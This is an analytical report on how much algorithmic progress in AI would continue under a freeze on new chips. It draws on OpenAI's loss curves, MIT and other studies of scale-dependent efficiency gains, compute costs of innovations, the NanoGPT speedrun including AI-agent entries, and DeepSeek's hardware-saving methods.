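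Some of the change may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average over tokens, so cutting the same text into fewer, longer tokens changes the loss even if the model is equally good. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and notes that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. These doubts mainly affect how steep the break is. The tokenizer change, for instance, came well before 2026.

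### Rival explanations for the jump

OpenAI may simply have trained larger models on its growing stock of chips. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that tests before a big training run now take as much computation as an entire training run took 18 months earlier, according to *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from more efficient ones. If larger runs caused most of it, a chip freeze would have prevented most of it.

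Better algorithms and data are also plausible sources of the gains. Altman has said that research produced major breakthroughs in the six months before he spoke, although he called computing power the main constraint. Raschka expects part of the gains in pretraining to come from mundane choices, such as how much code to include in the training text. Developers could still make such choices during a freeze, but each can produce a gain only once.

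AI systems may have sped up the research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that coding agents help the company's researchers write more code and run more experiments, while people still set priorities and judge results. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) puts the speed-up from additional AI labour at about twofold, but warns that progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow.

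A fourth explanation is that OpenAI applied two years of stored research at once. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI then had five or six months before the GPT-6.2 models, enough for one or more larger training runs if each takes three to four months, as outsiders estimate. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain.

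The stored-research account fits the timing best, because Spud appeared almost exactly at the break. It also explains why the earlier line is so flat. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years before. If the account is right, the rapid fall in 2026 was a one-off, and the average over the whole period better reflects OpenAI's underlying progress.

OpenAI's flat years also resemble a freeze in one respect, since pretraining hardly scaled while research continued. Capability kept rising, mostly through post-training and reasoning, although loss barely changed. The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI's total computing power was growing about fourfold a year, so its researchers had more and more chips for experiments and reinforcement learning. And if the later models took much less computation to train than GPT-4 did, equal loss would mean that efficiency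 had improved considerably, but OpenAI has not said how much they took.

A longer pause would probably build up more unused research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect this if companies agree not to train models below a certain loss. Researchers would keep finding better methods that went unused, and a company could catch up very quickly if it later broke the limit or the limit ended. In a chip freeze, companies could use most new methods immediately on the chips they had. Only methods that help in larger training runs would have to wait, so the backlog would be smaller, but the end of the freeze could still bring a sudden improvement.

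Anthropic's losses can help test these explanations. A backlog of OpenAI's research should affect only OpenAI, while AI help or a general growth in computing power should speed up both companies at around the same time. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve beside OpenAI's in December 2026. Loss falls over time in both, as every explanation predicts, so the test is whether Anthropic's loss also began to fall several times faster in early 2026. The levels of the two curves are a poor guide because the companies may use different tokenizers and training data.

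### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how fast models improve when their pretraining does not. It used 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging in size from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a line that predicts capability from loss and release date. He measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

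Among models with the same pretraining loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. That is about 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models over roughly the same period, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov found similar results when measuring loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's choice of code distorts its curve. At these rates, the score would rise by about 21 points over three years without any improvement in loss, instead of 40.

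Ivanov's figure of 6.9 points a year, which is for a fixed loss, could be too low or too high for a chip freeze. Loss could keep falling during a freeze, because better methods and data would let developers train better models on the same chips, and progress would then be faster than his figure. But developers were expanding reinforcement learning during the 18 months he studied, and his equation has no term for the computation they used on it. Part of the 6.9 points may therefore have come from a growing supply of chips, which post-training would not have in a freeze.

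Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers of open models can learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, an advantage the leading companies lack. Those companies may also have already made more of the easy gains in post-training. But a leading company that could no longer enlarge its pretraining runs would have a strong reason to move researchers and chips to reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic expects such a shift if companies agree to limit pretraining. Larsen and his co-authors think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into an AI system that outperforms human AI researchers.

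## Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Ivanov compared models with equal pretraining loss, whereas a chip freeze would hold the computation in the largest training runs roughly constant. Some better methods help far more in large runs than in small ones, so part of the yearly gain that researchers have measured may end when the runs stop growing.

### The gain as a function of computation

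A compute-equivalent gain is a single number, which fully describes an improvement only if it saves the same fraction of compute in every run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, replaces the number with a function, f(C). If the old algorithm reaches some loss with C FLOP, the new one reaches it with C / f(C). A gain is scale-invariant if f(C) is constant, and scale-dependent if f(C) rises with C.

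Two scaling laws show where such a rise can come from. Suppose that loss above its floor is a × C^(−p) for the old algorithm and b × C^(−q) for the new one. The two reach the same loss when

a × C^(−p) = b × (C / f)^(−q)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain stays constant. If q is larger than p, the new algorithm's loss falls faster as runs grow, so the gain increases. For example, if p/q is 0.75, the gain grows as C^0.25, and 10,000 times more computation raises it tenfold. A twofold gain when the old algorithm uses 10^18 FLOP would become a twentyfold gain when the old algorithm uses 10^22 FLOP.

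In this formula, C is the computation that the old algorithm uses. During a freeze, the fixed quantity is the computation a developer can put into the new run. If C stands for that instead, the gain is (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1), which grows a little faster. In the example, the exponent is 1/3 instead of 1/4, and 10,000 times more computation raises the gain about 22-fold.

### What the MIT experiments found

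Gundlach and colleagues first measured individual improvements. They took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and recorded how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising numbers before each step of a layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
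| Rotary embeddings | The original Transformer's code for word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

The gains from individual components do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate an early Transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, although multiplying the separately measured gains gives 3.55. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, while multiplication predicted 21.7. The researchers compare reverting a single component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much of a century's progress came from the engine.

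They then trained models of several sizes on web text to see how the gains scaled. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 fell with training compute C as C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer and as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, so p/q is about 0.72. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. The early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the components that developers added after 2017 hardly changed the slope.

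Finally, the researchers extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023, and combined them with estimates from other papers. This gave a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and text (Chinchilla) | 3.7 | 16% |
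| All scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |

Two changes whose gains grow with the size of the training run account for 88 per cent of the total gain. This share is calculated using logarithms because the gains multiply, so a 100-fold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one. The 22,000-fold estimate for the same period is 6.5 times as large as this total. Better data, better tokenizers or errors in the extrapolation might explain the difference.

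### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The second change in the table corrected a mistake about how to divide extra computation between a bigger model and more text. Training a Transformer takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that most of the extra computation should go into a bigger model. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computation, the first rule gives about 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as much text, while the second gives about 3.2 times as much of each.

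Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same computation, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests and beat Gopher by more than 7 points on MMLU.

This gain grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for it by assuming the Chinchilla loss equation is true and calculating how much computation a developer wastes by following the older rule. Near 10^19 FLOP, the two rules give almost the same model, so the gain is a factor of about 1. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the older rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The newer rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, and the gain is a factor of 3.7. By the same formula,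 the gain at 10^25 FLOP would be a factor of more than 40.

Developers probably never wasted that much, because they did not follow the older rule closely. For a run as large as GPT-3's, following it would have meant using roughly 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

### The choice of reference

After developers corrected the balance, they gained nothing more from the correction as their runs grew. The formula still shows a rising gain because it compares them with a hypothetical developer who keeps making the mistake in ever larger runs.

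The same thing happens with the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more computation than the last in line with the historical trend. The models' efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. The models are the same in both comparisons, and the algorithm doesn't change during the series.

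The baseline for progress during a freeze is the best method developers already use when the supply of new chips stops. Historical rates of improvement that use the LSTM as their baseline are a poor guide to progress after that point.

A freeze would have prevented less than the 88 per cent of progress that depended on scale. At 2017 training budgets, the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM, and developers would have kept that gain if the largest runs had stayed at that size. The Chinchilla correction would have brought almost nothing, but the scale-invariant changes would still have brought a 2.6-fold gain. The total would have been about 200-fold by 2023, or 1.6-fold a year since 2012, compared with 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, in growing runs.

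The outlook under a freeze is much worse if the count starts in 2017, when researchers had just invented the Transformer. Over the next six years, the gains are 2.6-fold at a fixed run size, or about 17 per cent a year, and about 44-fold with growing runs, or 1.9-fold a year. How much a freeze slows algorithmic progress therefore depends heavily on whether another invention like the Transformer arrives during it.

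These figures leave out gains from better data, which the MIT team did not test. Patel and Han found a similarly small gain from training recipes, 3.7-fold, and a much larger gain from data. Together, the two studies suggest that in a chip freeze without a major invention, most of the remaining gains in pretraining would come from data.

### A second study at two sizes

Sanderson and colleagues make the same split but call the two groups compute-dependent and compute-independent. They class a method as compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm in a small run but helps a great deal in a large one. They estimated each method's gain from the paper that introduced it or from later comparisons. They then tested five of the methods on two scaled-down copies of GPT-2, with about 50 million and about 110 million parameters. For each method, they counted the training steps a model using it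 needed to match what an unmodified model achieved in 50,000 steps.

| Method | Class | Estimate from the literature | Test, 50 million parameters | Test, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (each token relates to only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
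| Multi-query attention (saves memory when serving) | Dependent | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A value below 1 means the method made training less efficient. The two compute-dependent methods reduced efficiency in the smaller model and had values just below 1 in the larger one, as the classification predicts. The value of 0.96 for sparse attention is odd because the larger model ended with a lower loss with sparse attention than without it, which should give a gain above 1 by the paper's own method.

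The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, the methods would add little to a frontier run. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped early because a full-size model of this kind needs about 600,000 steps to finish. Still, the test does not show that these gains hold at every scale.

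Counting FLOP also misses some gains that would matter in a freeze. FlashAttention barely changes the number of operations, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. A laboratory with a fixed stock of accelerators is short of chip-hours, so finishing in two-thirds of the time is worth as much as having 50% more chips.

Josephson (2025), one of the co-authors, was more pessimistic than the paper. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, he estimated that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain, and called the rest "small peanuts". He still expected slow progress to continue on fixed hardware.

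### What a freeze would stop

When researchers call a method scale-dependent, they may mean that it helps only in large runs, that its advantage grows with the size of the run, or that nobody could have found it without large experiments. A method can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

If a method helps only above a certain scale, a freeze on new chips would not stop developers who have already passed that scale from using it. Reasoning is probably an example. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but became valuable at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. One cause may be that reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce, and a weak model produces too few. The leading laboratories would stay above any such threshold during a freeze because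 they would keep the chips they used to reach it. A smaller developer that had not yet reached it might be unable to.

If a method's advantage grows with the size of the run, a freeze holds the advantage at its current level. Suppose a new method gives a threefold gain in the largest runs, and the gain grows as C^(1/3), as in the example above. If training budgets kept growing at their historical rate, the gain would reach about 12 after three more years. In a freeze, it would stay near 3. A laboratory could raise it to about 4.8 by using more of its chips for longer to make its largest run four times bigger.

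The claim about discovery is the most damaging if true, because a freeze would then slow the arrival of new ideas as well as the gains from them. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on computation could have this effect, since a method that looks modest in a small test may greatly improve a large run. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, tested sparse attention and multi-query attention, and a researcher with only their smaller model would have rejected both.

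Yet the evidence on the two largest historical gains suggests otherwise. The MIT experiments found the Transformer about eight times as efficient as the LSTM in runs so small that one H100 could do them in seconds. They also found, using eight old chips, that the Transformer improved more steeply with scale. A gain can therefore grow with scale without being very hard to discover, as the Transformer's did.

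The Chinchilla correction is a harder case. It took Hoffmann and colleagues hundreds of training runs, some of them large. But *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) later traced most of the original error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They had left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, which makes up a large part of a small model. Pearce and Song trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. They found that N should grow as C^0.49, close to the Chinchilla rule, when they counted every parameter, and as C^0.74, close to Kaplan's, when they left out the embeddings. So tiny experiments were enough to expose the mistake, at least for researchers who already knew what to check.

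Josephson reports Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most researchers had a few years ago. That reply matters less for a laboratory that keeps its chips during a freeze than for a developer that never had them. If OpenAI used 40 per cent of its end-of-2025 fleet for experiments, at 40 per cent of top speed, it could complete nearly 9,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year, or about 90 runs of 10^26. A freeze would cap the number of large experiments, so laboratories would have to choose among them more carefully, but they could keep running them.

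### How far the extrapolation can carry

The estimate of the largest single gain, a factor of 352 from the LSTM to the Transformer, comes from models far smaller than any that developers use. In the Epoch AI article, Ho describes the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Checking the result directly would require training a plain LSTM with 10^22 FLOP, which no developer has a commercial reason to do.

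Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP the same, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with 3,360 for the unchanged gap. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gave 6,930 for the same period, about twice the current figure.

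The estimated share of the gain due to scale-dependent changes has been much steadier. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper, put it at 91 per cent in its summary of the first version, which extrapolated to the larger budgets of 2025. The conference abstract gives close to 90 per cent, and the current version gives 88 per cent. Most of the gain came from the same two changes even when the researchers varied the exponents. So the evidence that scale-dependent changes dominated is stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

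A scaling law may also not hold outside the range where researchers fitted it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, treats scaling laws as local descriptions whose slopes can differ between regimes. Kaplan's rule, for example, was based mostly on models with fewer than 100 million parameters, and it failed when developers applied it to models a thousand times larger. The MIT experiments used even smaller models than Kaplan's.

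Estimates of the Transformer's exponent also differ between studies. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093, while the Chinchilla study found 0.154 with different text and a different tokenizer. That difference is more than twice the gap between the Transformer and the LSTM. The MIT experiments compare the two designs more fairly, since both learned from the same text, but nobody knows whether the gap would be the same with other data.

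Better settings for LSTMs might narrow their gap with Transformers, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Longer passages would probably have widened the gap. The MIT models read only 128 tokens at a time, while Kaplan and colleagues used passages of 1,024 tokens and found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones.

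The original Transformer paper allows a rough check at a larger scale. The basic model's 23-fold gain came at 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The same method, applied to Sanderson and colleagues' figures, gives a gain of about 52-fold over a different rival for the larger version, which used 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. If the two rivals were equally good for their size, the gain grew roughly as C^0.4, close to the C^0.39 that the MIT exponents imply. The agreement is encouraging, but it rests on only two pairs of systems, and these runs were hundreds of times smaller than the 2023 budget.

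Mixture of experts may be a third scale-dependent change. The MIT total counts it as a constant factor of 2. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, cites one estimate of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20-fold at 10^20, both rising with scale. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a model that uses one-eighth of its network for each token gains about 3-fold, but only if it trains on three times as much text per active parameter as an ordinary model would need. Comparisons often understate the gain because they give both models the same amount of text. If this is right, even less of the historical progress came from scale-invariant changes, and developers would also need more text to get the full benefit.

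### Whether the pattern will hold

Scale-dependent changes need not account for most future progress, even if they accounted for most past progress. Forethought argues that the finding can support either side of the debate over progress on fixed hardware.

The pessimistic argument extrapolates from past progress. Using figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 in growing training runs, but only about every 13 months in runs held at 10^18 FLOP. The Transformer accounted for nearly all of the progress at that fixed size.

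The optimistic argument starts from the same finding. If each range of run sizes has its own set of useful methods, which help only once runs are large enough, then the number of methods in past ranges is weak evidence about the number in the current one. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked more bluntly who could know what would happen after a third change like the first two.

Forethought also expects good methods to be easier to notice in large runs. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM today, because it might still be 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. Researchers in 2017 had a much smaller margin.

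In a freeze, researchers could not use methods that only work in larger training runs, but they could keep searching for methods that work at the current largest size. Those methods are probably the least explored, because frontier developers have had only a short time with their largest runs. Any new ones would also help immediately, since the chips to run them at that size already exist. This gives some reason to expect faster progress than runs held at 10^18 FLOP suggest, at least in the first years.

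Ho is more sceptical. He accepts that researchers might find methods that greatly improve performance with the same training compute, but thinks they are probably hard to find, because otherwise someone would have found them already. He is less sure that the bottleneck applies to data, where better reinforcement learning exercises might keep raising capability without larger runs.

The historical record gives only a crude estimate of the chance that a freeze would include another such gain. The MIT study identified two major scale-dependent changes in 11 years. If such changes arrived at random at that rate, a four-year freeze would have about a 50 per cent chance of containing at least one. The chance falls to about 30 per cent without the Chinchilla correction, which repaired an error and is unlikely to be followed by another correction as large. Many more people now work on the problem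 than in 2017, which should raise the odds. But computation for experiments grew quickly throughout those 11 years, and it would not do so in a freeze.

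## What has been achieved on small or restricted hardware

Whether a fixed stock of chips would slow the search for better methods depends partly on how much computation the search takes. Many good methods took little computation to find, but the amount needed has been rising quickly.

### What 36 innovations cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computation it took to develop the methods in two leading open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in these models, from the Transformer to techniques for spreading a model over many chips. For each one, he added up the computation for every model trained for the paper that introduced it, including side experiments, and recorded how fast the researchers' hardware was.

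Many of the compute totals are tiny by current standards. The Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed could do the same work in just over a day.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation. Most rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers could check them in a few steps instead of training a whole model. But they often needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips, was developed on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, and the largest cluster in the catalogue was as fast as about 480.

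Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on computing. About half would still have been possible if the limit had been the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or if it had been eight H100s. He concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on AI chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. A chip freeze would restrict researchers far less than either cap, since OpenAI would keep well over a million H100-equivalents.

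### The rising price

In Barnett's data, the growth in computation per innovation is less reassuring than the amounts used. Excluding innovations that took almost no computation, the FLOP used to develop each one grew 2.53-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money. If these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

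The finding that half the innovations fit under the GPT-2 cap also depends heavily on the older ones. In Barnett's full list, about three-quarters of the 28 innovations from before 2024 fit under the cap, but none of the eight from 2024 do. Seven of those eight used more than 30 times GPT-2's training compute.

In a freeze, this growth would gradually reduce the number of experiments a laboratory could run. On the assumptions used earlier for its fleet, OpenAI's experiment chips at the end of 2025 could complete nearly 9,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP a year. If the computation needed for each innovation grew 2.53-fold every year, the same chips could complete about 3,500 projects a year after one year and 550 after three. Even 550 is a lot of projects, but most research ideas fail.

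Researchers may have used more computation because new ideas required it or because they had it. Barnett found that projects with faster hardware also used more FLOP, which fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, growth in the computation used would stop when the supply of chips did, and research would lose little. Barnett expects researchers short of computing power to run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner.

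His estimates also leave out several costs:

- Failed experiments that never reached a published paper.
- Later tests of whether a method still works in large runs.
- Earlier research on which each innovation built.
- Innovations in closed models, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.
- Research on post-training.

The later tests probably matter most in a freeze. A method that took 10^20 FLOP to invent may need a far larger trial before a developer risks using it in a frontier training run, and small tests poorly predict the benefits of methods whose gains grow with scale. Barnett notes that his totals are a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on what they needed, because they could have used less.

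### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows what people can do when their hardware never improves. Contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time is the record. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) takes this target from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, which trained in 45 minutes. Contestants may change almost anything except the text, so the contest doesn't measure the effect of better data, which was the largest source of gains in Patel and Han's experiment.

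| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Rotary embeddings and better-tuned training steps |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new rule for adjusting parameters |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several newer design features, including a different function inside each layer |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | FlexAttention, software that handles long passages efficiently (the previous record was 7.2 minutes) |
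| January 2025 | 3.0 minutes | Many smaller changes |
| March 2026 | 1.4 minutes | Many smaller changes |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | An adjustable gate in the attention layers |
| Mid-2026 | 77.5 seconds | Changes found by an AI system |

The overall gain is about 35-fold in a little over two years, with no new chips, but progress was uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, by which time contestants had used most of the well-known techniques, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. In May 2026, three Yale students took 0.6 seconds off the record after dozens of failed experiments (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*).

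Much of the early progress came from ideas that already existed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the 77 records that contestants had set by March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6. Nearly all the first 20 records used borrowed or adapted ideas, while a third of the later ones used ideas that contestants had invented.

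The period after January 2025 is therefore a better guide to progress during a chip freeze, because contestants had mostly caught up with published research by then. The record fell from 3.0 to 1.43 minutes over the next 14 months, about 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han's small models improved at the same rate with the help of better data.

These gains took little computing power. In a follow-up study, METR (2026) interviewed two contestants who had set 25 records between them. Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing. They said contestants usually tried ideas on a single H100 or a free online service and used all eight chips only for final tests. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them said. From the interviews and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record, METR calculated that a 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours of human work. This figure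 hardly changed while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, though METR doubts it would stay level over a wider range.

If each 1 per cent gain in speed takes 16 hours, doubling the speed takes about 1,100 hours, or roughly half a year of one person's work. The true figure is higher, because METR could not count all the time that contestants spent thinking or the research that inspired them. METR also found that original ideas took about eight times as much effort per 1 per cent gain as borrowed ones.

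### AI agents in the speedrun

By April 2026, the official history listed four records credited to AI agents working with people. METR judged all four to be real improvements but none to be a deep idea, and noted that recent human records looked similar. One agent found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed.

METR then tested six models directly, starting from a record training time of 85.6 seconds. It gave each agent up to $10,000 and 32 H100s for up to five days. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 per cent faster, roughly what a person achieves in one or two records. Two older models made no real progress. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost, partly because METR's setup encouraged agents to keep all the chips busy.

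Later models did much better. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the training recipe. In its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running for two weeks in May cut the number of steps from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. They used about 14,000 hours of Nvidia H200 chip time, equivalent to running an eight-chip machine for 73 days.

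The company then ran 18 models without internet access, so that they could not copy the latest human records. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Claude Fable 5 reduced 3,290 steps to 2,726 in about nine days, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the best human result of 2,600. The models found mostly the same ideas. The stronger ones did better because they tested those ideas more carefully and went back to ones that had failed under an earlier recipe. None found a fundamentally new method.

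An automated research system built by the company Recursive set the fastest time in the table. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, it beat the human record of 79.7 seconds with a time of 77.5. Amazon, which is supplying Recursive with computing power, announced the result in July 2026 as one of three benchmark records. The margin is under 3 per cent, but contestants had already been improving the same small program for two years.

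### Whether the results carry over to large models

A frontier model may have a thousand or more times as many parameters as the speedrun's model. Jordan concedes that some of the methods probably will not scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a limit on how strongly the model can favour any one token.

He also reports that in October 2024 he applied the speedrun's methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times as many as the speedrun's model. It matched GPT-2 of that size on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, for $233 of computing, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The methods therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, while the speedrun's records at the time were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the starting point. This suggests that about two-thirds of the gain remained at the larger size, although the two comparisons do not measure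 quite the same thing.

The training method Muon is the best evidence that small experiments can help large models. Jordan found that a standard method needed 1.5 times as much text as Muon to train a model equally well, and that Muon added less than 2 per cent to the training time. METR notes that developers later used it to train two large models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Its inventors had refined many of its details in an even smaller-scale contest to classify tiny pictures.

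But speedrun contestants only have to reach an old level of performance faster, not train a better model. They can also test an idea in a couple of minutes, while a frontier developer may wait weeks to learn whether a change works at full size. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from such a contest scale or would help in real training. The speedrun is good evidence that small models would keep getting cheaper to train during a freeze, but much weaker evidence about how far frontier capability would rise.

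### DeepSeek's methods

Chinese laboratories are the closest real example of developers working with restricted hardware. The United States has limited sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, versions of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips.

Several of DeepSeek's methods save computation or get around hardware limits:

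- **Mixture of experts.** V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token.
- **Multi-head latent attention.** A model that is writing text stores information about every earlier token, which fills a chip's memory. DeepSeek's version stores a compressed form.
- **Eight-bit arithmetic.** DeepSeek did much of V3's training with shorter numbers than usual, which are faster to process and take less memory.
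- **Multi-token prediction.** V3 learned to predict more than one token ahead, which gives more training signal from each passage and can speed up writing.

DeepSeek measured the combined effect of the first two methods in its 2024 report on V2, the model before V3. V2 performed better than an earlier DeepSeek model, cost 42.5 per cent less to train, needed 93 per cent less memory for earlier tokens and could produce text up to 5.8 times as fast. V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million on the largest Llama 3 model, which was roughly as capable.

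That elevenfold gap exaggerates DeepSeek's lead over the field. Meta chose a simpler design without mixture of experts, and closed American laboratories don't publish figures that would allow a fairer comparison. DeepSeek's total also excludes its earlier research and trial runs.

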